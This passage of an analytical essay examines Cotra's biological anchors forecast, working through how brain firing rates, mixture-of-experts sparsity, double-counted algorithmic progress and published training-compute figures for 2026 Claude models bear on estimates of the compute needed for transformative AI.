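Cotra uses the brain's firing rate a second time when she estimates how often the network runs. A synapse receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second, so if parameters are like synapses, the network should use each one about that often. A dense network uses every parameter on every pass, so it would run only about once a second. Her estimate therefore represents the brain's sparse firing, in which different synapses are active at different moments, as a small number of dense passes.

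An MoE can reach the same rate of use in a more brain-like way. If it ran 15 times per second and used 3% of its parameters each time, it would use each parameter about once every two seconds on average. When explaining the ratio of compute to parameters, Cotra mentions that a model may use only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass, and gives GShard as an example. But her parameter estimate still assumes the fixed ratio of 30.

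### What a tenfold change in brain compute does

Suppose the brain's compute is ten times as high as Cotra assumed, because synapses do more computation or because a machine can't skip the silent ones. The table shows how this changes the calculation for a neural network anchor with a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short-horizon range.

| Quantity | Central value | With ten times the run-time compute |
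|---|---|---|
| Run-time compute (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training samples | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³⁴ |

Each sample takes ten times as much compute, and the model needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many samples. Training compute therefore rises 63 times. Cotra gives the same rule in rounder terms: one order of magnitude in run-time compute shifts training compute by about two. (The central value in the table is higher than her median of 10³¹, which comes from combining full probability distributions instead of single values.)

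The result depends on the exponent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. In a comment on nostalgebraist's 2022 post about the paper, Jacob Hilton points out that this replaces Cotra's exponent of 0.8 with 1. The tenfold change would then raise training compute 100-fold.

The lifetime anchor rises only tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP before Cotra's adjustments, because the number of seconds in a childhood doesn't depend on how much the brain computes. The genome anchor also rises tenfold, because its parameter count is fixed. The evolution anchor does too, if the change applies to worms as well as humans.

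Larger corrections widen this difference. If neurons average one spike per second, a forecaster who counted an update at every synapse each millisecond would raise the lifetime anchor by a factor of 1,000 and the neural network anchors by a factor of about 250,000.

These factors delay a forecast by less time than their size suggests. If effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, a factor of 63 takes a little over three years to make up. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the delay is about 21 months. The factor of 250,000 would take nearly ten years at the slower rate and just over five at the faster one. These delays assume that the growth rate stays constant.

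### Why mixture-of-experts models don't fit the formula

Cotra's formula gives a model one parameter count, which determines both how much compute it uses and how much data it needs. An MoE has separate counts for total and active parameters, and in Kimi K2 the total is 32 times the active count. Applying that ratio to Cotra's central model gives very different answers depending on what the forecaster holds fixed.

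| What the forecaster does | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute relative to the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps run-time compute fixed and uses active parameters for P | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | The same |
| Keeps run-time compute fixed and uses total parameters for P | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 16 times as much |
| Keeps total parameters fixed and uses them for P | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹² | 1/32 as much |

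None of these calculations matches the experiments, in which an MoE needs roughly a third to a seventh of a dense model's training compute to reach the same loss. The first two hold run-time compute fixed, so they describe a better model than the forecast needs. The third assumes that a sparse model is as good as a dense one with the same total number of parameters, which overstates how good the sparse model is.

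Cotra's neural network anchors assume that a transformative model takes a fixed amount of compute to run. nostalgebraist noticed that this assumption had an odd consequence when the Chinchilla results came out. The results showed developers how to get better models from the same training compute, which ought to bring transformative AI closer. Yet they pushed the forecast's date back, because the size of the model stayed fixed while its data requirement grew. An MoE would have the same effect if a forecaster kept the run-time compute at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and added data.

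It is safer to calculate the dense model's training compute first, then divide it once by a compute multiplier measured at equal loss. Dividing the run-time compute instead would exaggerate the saving, because it would lower the estimates of both parameters and training data. A multiplier of 7 would become 7^1.8, or about 33.

Forecasters can also estimate the compute requirement without using the brain as a reference. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates it from scaling laws for neural networks, then combines that estimate with trends in investment, hardware prices and algorithms. Firing rates don't affect such a forecast, but MoEs do, through both the scaling law and the trend in algorithms.

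### How much algorithmic progress comes from experts

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. A trend measured this way doesn't separate the effect of mixture-of-experts models (MoEs) from the effects of other improvements.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the trend from hundreds of published models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without each change and extrapolated the results to the compute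 budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Compute saving | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times | 16% |
| MoEs | 2 times | 9% |
| Other changes they tested | 1.3 times | 3% |

Together these give about 3,360 times, leaving a gap of 6.5 times. The total is very sensitive to how quickly LSTMs fall behind as compute grows. Changing that rate by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to about 36,000 times, even when the curve still matches the experimental results at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

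Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoEs. Their figure of 2 is a rough upper limit drawn from other papers, some of which are a poor guide to this question. For example, Li and colleagues compared models at equal memory, which understates the saving for a developer who can add memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests raising the figure to 3 to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3, but only as a guess prompted by a reader's comment. Experiments by Abnar and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues support a figure of 3 to 7 at current levels of sparsity.

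The estimates differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, before DeepSeekMoE's smaller experts and the newer scaling laws. A factor of 2 may be fair for the models they cover but too low for 2026 models. If the factor were 7 and everything else stayed the same, MoEs would account for about 21% of the total gain instead of 9%.

The saving may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant, so a series of ever-larger MoEs shows no progress relative to dense transformers trained with the same compute. The same series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. In Tian and colleagues' law, however, ten times as much compute raises an MoE's multiplier by 16–26%. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, MoEs would improve by roughly 10–15% a year relative to dense transformers, if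 the law holds for such large training runs.

The choice of comparison matters for Cotra's model because Cotra states its compute requirements in terms of 2020 methods. Developers had already switched to transformers by then, so transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs should not reduce the requirements further, even though it makes up most of the historical gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account.

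### Counting the same saving twice

Forecasters count the compute saved by MoEs twice if they lower an anchor to account for it and then apply a trend in algorithmic progress that already includes MoEs.

Suppose the trend reduces the required compute threefold each year, or 243 times in five years, and that a sevenfold saving from MoEs is part of it. These are the possible calculations:

| Method | Separate MoE saving | Other progress applied | Total reduction |
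|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full trend only | – | 243 times | 243 times |
| Separate MoEs and remove them from the trend | 7 times | 35 times | 243 times |
| Separate MoEs but keep the full trend | 7 times | 243 times | 1,701 times |

The last method makes the requirement seven times too low. The second method is correct but needs a slower trend, a factor of about 2 a year instead of 3. With a multiplier of 2, the corrected trend would be a factor of 2.6 a year.

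A forecaster who measured progress among dense models only could add a separate saving for MoEs without double counting. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, so their trend can't include the gains from later MoE designs. But extending that trend to 2030 assumes that new savings will keep arriving at the same rate, and some of those savings may come from better MoEs.

The same mistake is possible with the brain estimate. Carlsmith's count already leaves out silent synapses, so dividing his figure by 1,000 because few synapses are active at any moment would exclude the silent ones twice.

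Savings from different inventions can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made to transformers since 2017. The savings measured one at a time multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but the four improvements together reduced compute by a factor of only 1.33. A forecaster who multiplies an MoE's saving by separately measured savings from pruning, silent units and better training methods will probably overstate the total.

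Gains in hardware utilisation can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, utilisation falls to 40% because the chips have trouble exchanging data, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. An analyst who calculates the company's compute from its number of chips and a constant 60% utilisation has already included this recovery, so also calling it a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement would double-count it. Very sparse MoEs tend to lower utilisation, so software that restores it could easily be counted as both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

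### What the forecast got wrong

By February 2026, the forecast was old enough to check. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's estimates, drawing on John Crox's earlier assessment of Davidson's model. The table shows annual growth. The forecast's figure for physical compute is the total divided by algorithmic progress.

| | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
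|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute. She left out the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the error in the first row. The error in algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, the two errors together understate the growth of effective compute by a factor of about 230, which is larger than the factor of 63 from a tenfold error in brain compute.

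Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years. That means it halved every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress than this because nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative task. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment explains about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of AlexNet, an easy target on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

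When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043, the date in Davidson's own version, to 2030. The choice of anchor mattered less. According to Alexander, keeping only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the figure of 3.0 for algorithms, arguing that Epoch AI's trend mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's figure. That estimate excludes better training data, which the essay treats separately and considers important. It also excludes reasoning and reinforcement learning, which are hard to express as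 gains in efficiency. A forecast needs the total fall in compute for a given ability, whatever its source, so 30% is probably too low even if the essay is right about the core algorithm.

MoEs could explain a substantial part of Cotra's error. Over five years, algorithms improve about 65 times more at a rate of 3.0 times a year than at 1.3 times a year. If developers gained the whole saving from MoEs in those five years, and Epoch AI's trend includes that saving, a multiplier of 2 would account for 17% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and a multiplier of 7 would account for 47%.

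## Do dense-FLOP anchors overstate or understate the compute required?

For the models that developers actually build, dense-FLOP anchors are more likely to overstate the compute required than understate it. Developers can train sparse models with less compute than the dense models behind the anchors, though sparsity seems to explain only a small part of the overstatement. The anchors could be too low for a machine that copies the brain's circuits, because current chips would also have to process the zeros for inactive neurons.

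### How 10¹⁴ operations become 10¹⁷

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC would be enough.

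Jacob Cannell, who had criticised a draft of the post, accepts 10¹⁴ as the median number of spikes that reach synapses each second. He objects that these are highly sparse operations, while a GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrices. In the cortex, he says, at least nine in ten of the possible local connections are missing, so a matrix that holds 10¹⁴ synapses has at least 10¹⁵ entries. If the program runs the whole matrix 100 times per second, the count is

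10¹⁵ entries × 100 steps per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

The thousandfold increase combines a factor of 10 from missing connections and a factor of 100 from silent synapses, since each synapse receives about one spike in 100 steps. Forecasters on the website Metaculus reached a similar figure. Byrnes reports that their median estimate for human-level AGI, five years after its first demonstration, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

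Cannell is right that the usual brain estimate leaves out synapses where no spike arrives. His density of 10% is also plausible for nearby neurons, for which anatomical figures suggest 4% to 44%. Long-distance wiring is far sparser, so a program that stored the entire brain as one matrix would waste much more than a factor of 10, but no programmer would write it that way.

It is less certain that the machine has to process the zeros. GPUs can't skip scattered zeros efficiently, but they can skip the unselected experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K2 leaves out about 97% of its parameters for each token this way. The thousandfold penalty therefore applies to a program that reproduces the brain's scattered pattern of activity.

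Even then, the anchors would rise less than a thousandfold. Cannell starts from one operation per arriving spike, while Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already allows ten, and Cotra raises that estimate to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model. Cannell's 10¹⁷ is only ten times Cotra's figure. Using it would raise her neural network anchors about 63-fold and delay the forecast by a few years at most. The gap would be wider if each synapse needed ten operations per spike, because a dense program would then have to perform all ten at every step, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

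### Memory sets the number of chips

Cannell expects memory bandwidth to limit such a machine more than arithmetic does. When only one copy of the model runs, the chip uses each weight once per fetch. At one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second require 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes per second, so the model needs 100 of these GPUs.

That figure shouldn't be paired with the 10¹⁷, because it assumes the cards fetch only the weights that a spike reaches. The table applies the same method to denser programs, at one byte per weight.

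| What the program processes | Operations per second | Cards needed for arithmetic | Cards needed for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only synapses where a spike arrives | 10¹⁴ | 1–2 | 100 |
| All 10¹⁴ synapses, 100 times per second | 10¹⁶ | 120 | 10,000 |
| Missing connections as well | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 100,000 |

The synapses also have to be stored. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill about 4,200 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. That is about 40 times the 100 cards needed for bandwidth in the sparse case, so memory capacity is the tighter limit there. Chips of the GB300's generation have much more memory, and about 190 of them could hold the synapses at four bits per synapse.

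These figures are for running a single copy. Arithmetic, rather than bandwidth, would limit the dense programs when batches are large, as they are in training or in a service that runs thousands of copies together. Bandwidth is therefore a reason to expect expensive inference, but it does little to raise an estimate of training compute.

### Software that doesn't copy neurons

Byrnes disagrees with the objection because he thinks programmers who understood how the brain learns could write its learning method in a form that suits silicon, without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. The simulation takes orders of magnitude more work to get the same answer.

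To account for this, Byrnes would reduce the compute estimate by "maybe a factor of 100", but offers no derivation. A later addition to the post gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, while 25-megahertz PCs had run good-enough versions in the 1990s. Judged by clock speed alone, the perfect copy took 120 times as much compute. This shows that a saving of that size is possible for a device whose design is completely known, but nobody knows the brain's design that well.

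He gave a more specific example in the discussion of the post. The brain may represent a thing by a random, sparse set of active neurons from a large pool, whereas a program could give it a serial number. If the pool has 10,000 neurons and 200 are active for each of 1,000 things, a ten-bit number is enough to tell the things apart. However, sets of neurons can overlap when the things they represent are similar, and serial numbers lose that information. A program that needed it would have to store it another way, such as in a vector of a few hundred numbers.

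The same argument applies to memory. The visual cortex has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns, and Byrnes thinks each has to learn separately to detect edges. An artificial image network can use the same set of weights at every position, which saves storage and training examples, although it still has to do the multiplications at each one.

Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He assumed that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader mentioned people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised about 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes 100 times per second, but it could read 100 gigabytes only ten times per second and couldn't hold it all, so the claim about a single gaming PC looks weaker. Even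 so, 100 gigabytes is a thousandth of the storage in Cannell's calculation.

### Larger, sparser circuits and scarce data

Cannell responds that storing information compactly requires more computation. For example, some neural networks store a three-dimensional scene compactly but use all their parameters to compute each point. A large lookup table takes far more space but needs only a few steps per point. He thinks the language areas of the cortex compute much the same thing as a language model, but with a larger, sparser circuit. If so, compressing the brain's synapses into a small dense network would increase the operations needed for each thought.

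Byrnes replies that if sparse storage saved that much computation, the brain would do more with each FLOP than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He assumes that a tenth of the cortex does work comparable to GPT-3's and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which would make GPT-3 about ten times as efficient as the brain.

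But the usual six FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹² FLOP per token for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which shrinks GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, a figure Cannell also considers reasonable, the brain has the advantage by about the same factor. Nobody knows whether one token corresponds to one thought, either. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the brain's sparse circuit saves operations.

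Training data better distinguishes the brain from language models. Cannell estimates that the brain's language areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² sparse operations while a person grows up, whereas training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 also trained on perhaps a hundred to a thousand times as much text. He concludes that the brain resembles a very large model trained on little data. A child can't live for thousands of years to collect more, so evolution added synapses, which are comparatively easy to add.

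This explains the brain's size but weakens the case for a higher anchor. If dense chips need 1,000 operations for each sparse one, reproducing the language areas' development would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 to 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3. But a developer with enough text would do better to train the smaller network for longer. Cannell says developers have done this because their GPUs are short of memory and text is plentiful.

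The penalty for zeros could return for abilities that a system must learn from few examples, such as how a particular company works, because the developer can't as easily use more data in place of a larger model. Experiments by Wu, Xiao and colleagues give this idea some support, since sparsely connected models gained more from repeated text than dense ones did. But the experiments used small language models and are weak evidence about learning on the job.

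The amount of training data also changes the estimate far more than sparsity does. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain compute as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites the writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training would take several hundred million times as much compute as a year of use. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes roughly 300,000 times as much compute as having it write ten tokens per second for a year.

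### Savings that the anchors leave out

Cotra's rule for training data comes from dense networks, so it leaves out the compute saved by mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In experiments at current levels of sparsity, MoEs needed 3 to 7 times less training compute than dense models to reach the same loss. They also take less compute to run. Abnar and colleagues' formula implies that an MoE using one expert in 8 has less than half as many active parameters as the dense model it matches. With one expert in 32, it has between a quarter and a third as many.

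Direct comparisons between models support this saving, but not the factor of 100 for not copying neurons. A forecast's trend in algorithmic progress may already include this saving.

The brain may also have more neurons than a machine would need, because active neurons use so much energy. In Levy and Baxter's model, if an active neuron uses 100 times as much energy as an inactive one, the most energy-efficient population has 3.3% of its neurons active. It needs 4.7 times as many neurons as a population of the same capacity with half its neurons active. If each neuron connects to the same share of the others in both populations, the larger one also has about 22 times as many connections.

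The sparse population would take 1.5 times as many operations to simulate as the half-active one if the program processed only active inputs, and 22 times as many if it processed every connection. So a designer with no energy limit could use fewer, busier units and avoid most of the penalty that Cannell describes. This is only an illustration, because the model concerns how much a population can represent, and a half-active network may not learn or compute as well.

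Energy is unlikely to be the only reason for the brain's size. A commenter whom Byrnes quotes suggests that brains have far more parameters than their information requires because the extra parameters help them learn from less data and make up for a 10-watt power budget and unreliable neurons. A machine has no 10-watt limit, but it may still have to learn from little data. How far the number of synapses overstates the compute required depends on which of these reasons matters most, and current evidence doesn't show which one does.

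### Does the brain match Kimi K2's 3.2%?

Some people have noticed that the brain's sparsity resembles that of a large mixture-of-experts model. By one comparison, 0.5% to 2.5% of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses are active at a time, while Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. If the optimal share were the same in both, a developer might use the brain to decide how sparse a future model should be.

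The comparison gives no time window for the brain's percentage. If spikes arrive at random, these windows would produce it:

| Average spikes per second | Window for 0.5% active | Window for 2.5% active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 ms | 250 ms |
| 0.2 | 25 ms | 130 ms |
| 1 | 5 ms | 25 ms |

At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 0.01% to 0.1% of synapses receive a spike in a one-millisecond window, which makes the brain 30 to 300 times as sparse as Kimi K2. A fairer match for a token might be the time a reader spends on a word, about a quarter of a second. Over that window, 2.5% of synapses are active at 0.1 spikes per second and 22% at one spike per second, so the brain could be slightly sparser than Kimi K2 or much denser.

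Kimi K2's percentage also has different causes from the brain's, since the best share of active parameters for an MoE depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. Even if the two percentages matched exactly, we couldn't infer total compute from them, because 3% of 10¹⁵ synapses is 1,000 times as many as 3% of 10¹² parameters.

### An MoE with as many parameters as the brain has synapses

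Another comparison starts from the number of synapses and works out what it would take to train an MoE of that size. It assumes 250 trillion total parameters, of which one in 32, or about 8 trillion, is active. It also assumes 350 training tokens per active parameter, which makes 2,700 trillion tokens. The published result is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the stated inputs give less:

6 × 8 × 10¹² parameters × 2.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

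The least certain input is the ratio of 350 tokens per parameter. It comes from multiplying the 40 tokens per parameter that suited Meta's dense Llama 3 by 1.5, because the best ratio seems to rise with scale, and by 6 for sparsity. The factor of 6 comes from the informal reading of Abnar and colleagues' graphs. Their fitted formula gives a factor of only 1.8, which would lower the ratio to 108 tokens per parameter and the total to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

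It also isn't clear why the model should have one parameter per synapse. A synapse's strength may hold only a few bits, and much of what the brain stores could be redundant, as it is in the edge detectors of the visual cortex. The comparison also assumes that the model needs the compute-optimal amount of data, 2,700 trillion tokens. Spread over a billion seconds of life, that would be 2.7 million tokens per second. People don't learn from nearly that much text, so the model would match the brain only in size.

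The result is still worth comparing with Cotra's central calculation, because the two models are almost the same size. Cotra's model, with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and a 32-second horizon, takes 2.1 × 10³² FLOP to train, about 1,600 times as much as the MoE. The MoE uses more training samples, but each takes roughly 1/6,800 as much compute. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 32 in this per-sample difference. The remaining factor of about 210 comes from Cotra's 32-second samples and the high run-time compute she assumes.

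With a compute multiplier of 7, a dense model that matched the MoE's quality would take about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the factor of 32 isn't a saving at equal quality.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Published figures for frontier models provide a rough test of the anchors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These include some models that advanced the state of the art, and many used considerably less. The total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

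Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed with 2020 methods, so a fair comparison must account for better algorithms since then. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have in 2020. The table shows how many times that 2020-equivalent amount each anchor requires.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Relative to 10²⁶ | Relative to 7 × 10²⁸ |
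|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 100 | 0.14 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 100,000 | 140 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 30 million | 41,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 300 million | 410,000 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10¹² | 1.4 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² |

After the adjustment, a model at the 10²⁶ limit has passed the median of the lifetime anchor but remains far below the others. Developers can therefore reach the frontier of 2026 with a tiny fraction of the compute that the high anchors assign to transformative AI. Those anchors could still be right, since they refer to AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, which the Claude models of 2026 haven't done. But they are right only if the remaining abilities need thousands or millions of times as much effective compute.

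Kaplan expects the frontier to keep advancing without such an increase in single training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, he thinks a developer that put no limit on its pace of research could stay at the frontier with runs of at most 10²⁶ FLOP. If models trained in runs of that size became transformative, every anchor except the lifetime one would probably have been much too high. Cannell's correction for zeros would have made the neural network anchors even less accurate.

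The figure covers most of the models but not necessarily the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's biggest models may have used more compute and suggests 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them. The short-horizon anchor would still be about 45 times too high for that model. The figure also covers only single training runs, and developers use much more compute on experiments and on generating training data. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

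We also can't tell from the figure how much sparsity contributed, because Anthropic hasn't published its models' total parameters, active parameters or amounts of training data. Nesov had guessed that earlier Opus models, Anthropic's second-largest kind, had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which makes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the statement, he changed the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which makes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but kept the same eightfold sparsity. The published limit fits many combinations of size, data and sparsity.

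If Nesov's new guess is right, a dense model with the same loss would need about 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That difference is too small to explain why the high anchors are so far away. Much of their height comes from horizon length. The short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors use the same estimate of the brain's compute, but their medians differ by a factor of 3,000.

Reinforcement learning makes the gains even harder to attribute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss before reinforcement learning but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. MoE multipliers compare models at equal loss, so they miss such improvements.

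### The size of each correction

The table lists the corrections for sparsity. They overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply them together. The corrections for chip time don't change the number of FLOP a model needs.

| Correction | Direction | Size | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the zeros in a copy of the brain's circuit | Up | 1,000 times from 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10 times from Cotra's 10¹⁶ | Running; raises the neural network training anchors about 63 times |
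| Fetch weights for one copy at a time | Up, in chips | About 80 times as many RTX 4090s as the arithmetic needs | Running |
| Use software that doesn't simulate neurons | Down | Perhaps 100 times, but this is a guess | Running; would also lower training anchors |
| Use fewer, busier units than the brain | Down | Up to 22 times on dense chips in a simple model; unknown in practice | Running; would also lower training anchors |
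| Train an MoE instead of a dense model | Down | 3–7 times at equal loss | Training, unless the trend already includes it |
| Run that MoE instead of the dense model | Down | About 2–3.5 times at equal loss | Running |
| Allow for very sparse MoEs using chips less efficiently | Up, in chip time | Up to 1.7 times | Training |
| Prune half the weights during training | Down | About 14%, if chips skip the zeros | Training |
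| Skip silent units in ordinary layers | Down, in chip time | About 17–21% faster on GPUs | Running; little or no proven saving in training |
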